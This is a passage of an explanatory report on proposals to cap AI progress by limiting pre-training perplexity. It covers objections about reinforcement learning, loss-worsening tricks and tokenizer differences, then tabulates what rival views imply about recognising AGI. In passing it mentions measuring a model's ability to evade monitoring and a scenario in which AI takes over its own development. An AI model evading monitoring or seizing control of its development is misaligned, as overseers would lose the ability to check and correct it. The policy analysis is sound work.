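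No perplexity score marks human-level ability. Pachocki does not know which new capabilities will appear in the range he mentions, so almost any surprising result could seem to confirm his forecast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would come with which scores. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, including those that taught models to reason at length, and perplexity alone would not have revealed it.

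Anthropic's chief science officer made a similar objection in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed the sharing of such data, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability:

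| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A pre-training perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think reinforcement learning on existing models might even be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, AI could pass one of the most important milestones with no change in pre-training perplexity.

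Kaplan also objected that developers could worsen a model's loss with almost no downside, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. A limit gives companies a reason to make their models look worse, though they usually try to make them look better on benchmarks.

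Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Two models could have the same total loss of 150 on a passage, but if one divides it into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1 and 0.75, even though they predicted the passage equally well. Davidmanheim notes that this would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character would remove this particular difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily provide a shared set of test texts.

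Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors check these measures from inside the companies. They would be a better guide than perplexity to whether AI had passed an important milestone, although the public would still have to rely on what the auditors could publish.

### What each view implies

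Some people on different sides have tried to find out where they disagree. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay for Asterisk magazine with Larsen, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. They agreed that a sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, but disagreed about how likely companies were to do so. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is about what AI can do, not whether other people would agree that AGI had arrived.

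The table lists what each view implies about possible observations. Most entries are inferences, because few people on any side have made forecasts this specific. The hindsight view and the view that AGI would be easy to miss imply nearly the same things about experts. They differ mainly over how soon large effects would follow and whether historians could agree on a date.

| Observation | AGI would be obvious | People will recognise AGI only in hindsight | AGI would be unprecedented but easy to miss | Do the views differ? |
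|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree before any system meets requirements fixed in advance | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| Experts disagree a year after a system meets them | Unlikely | Likely, until its effects are clear | Likely | **Yes** |
| A company fully automates AI research | Large effects soon make AGI plain to everyone | Most of the economy still takes decades to change | Large effects may come before outsiders know the cause | **Yes** |
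| AI becomes able to run its whole supply chain | People hand over the work quickly, and everyone notices | People hand it over slowly | People may hand it over within a few years, with doubt about when they finished | **Yes** |
| Rival companies agree on a list of remaining problems and a finish line | Likely, if AGI resembles the bomb | Unlikely | Unlikely | **Yes** |
| Loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.7 | No clear implication | No clear implication | No clear implication | No |
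| Historians date the arrival of AGI | They confirm the date that people gave at the time | They agree on a date that people missed at the time | They may agree only on a range of years | **Yes** |
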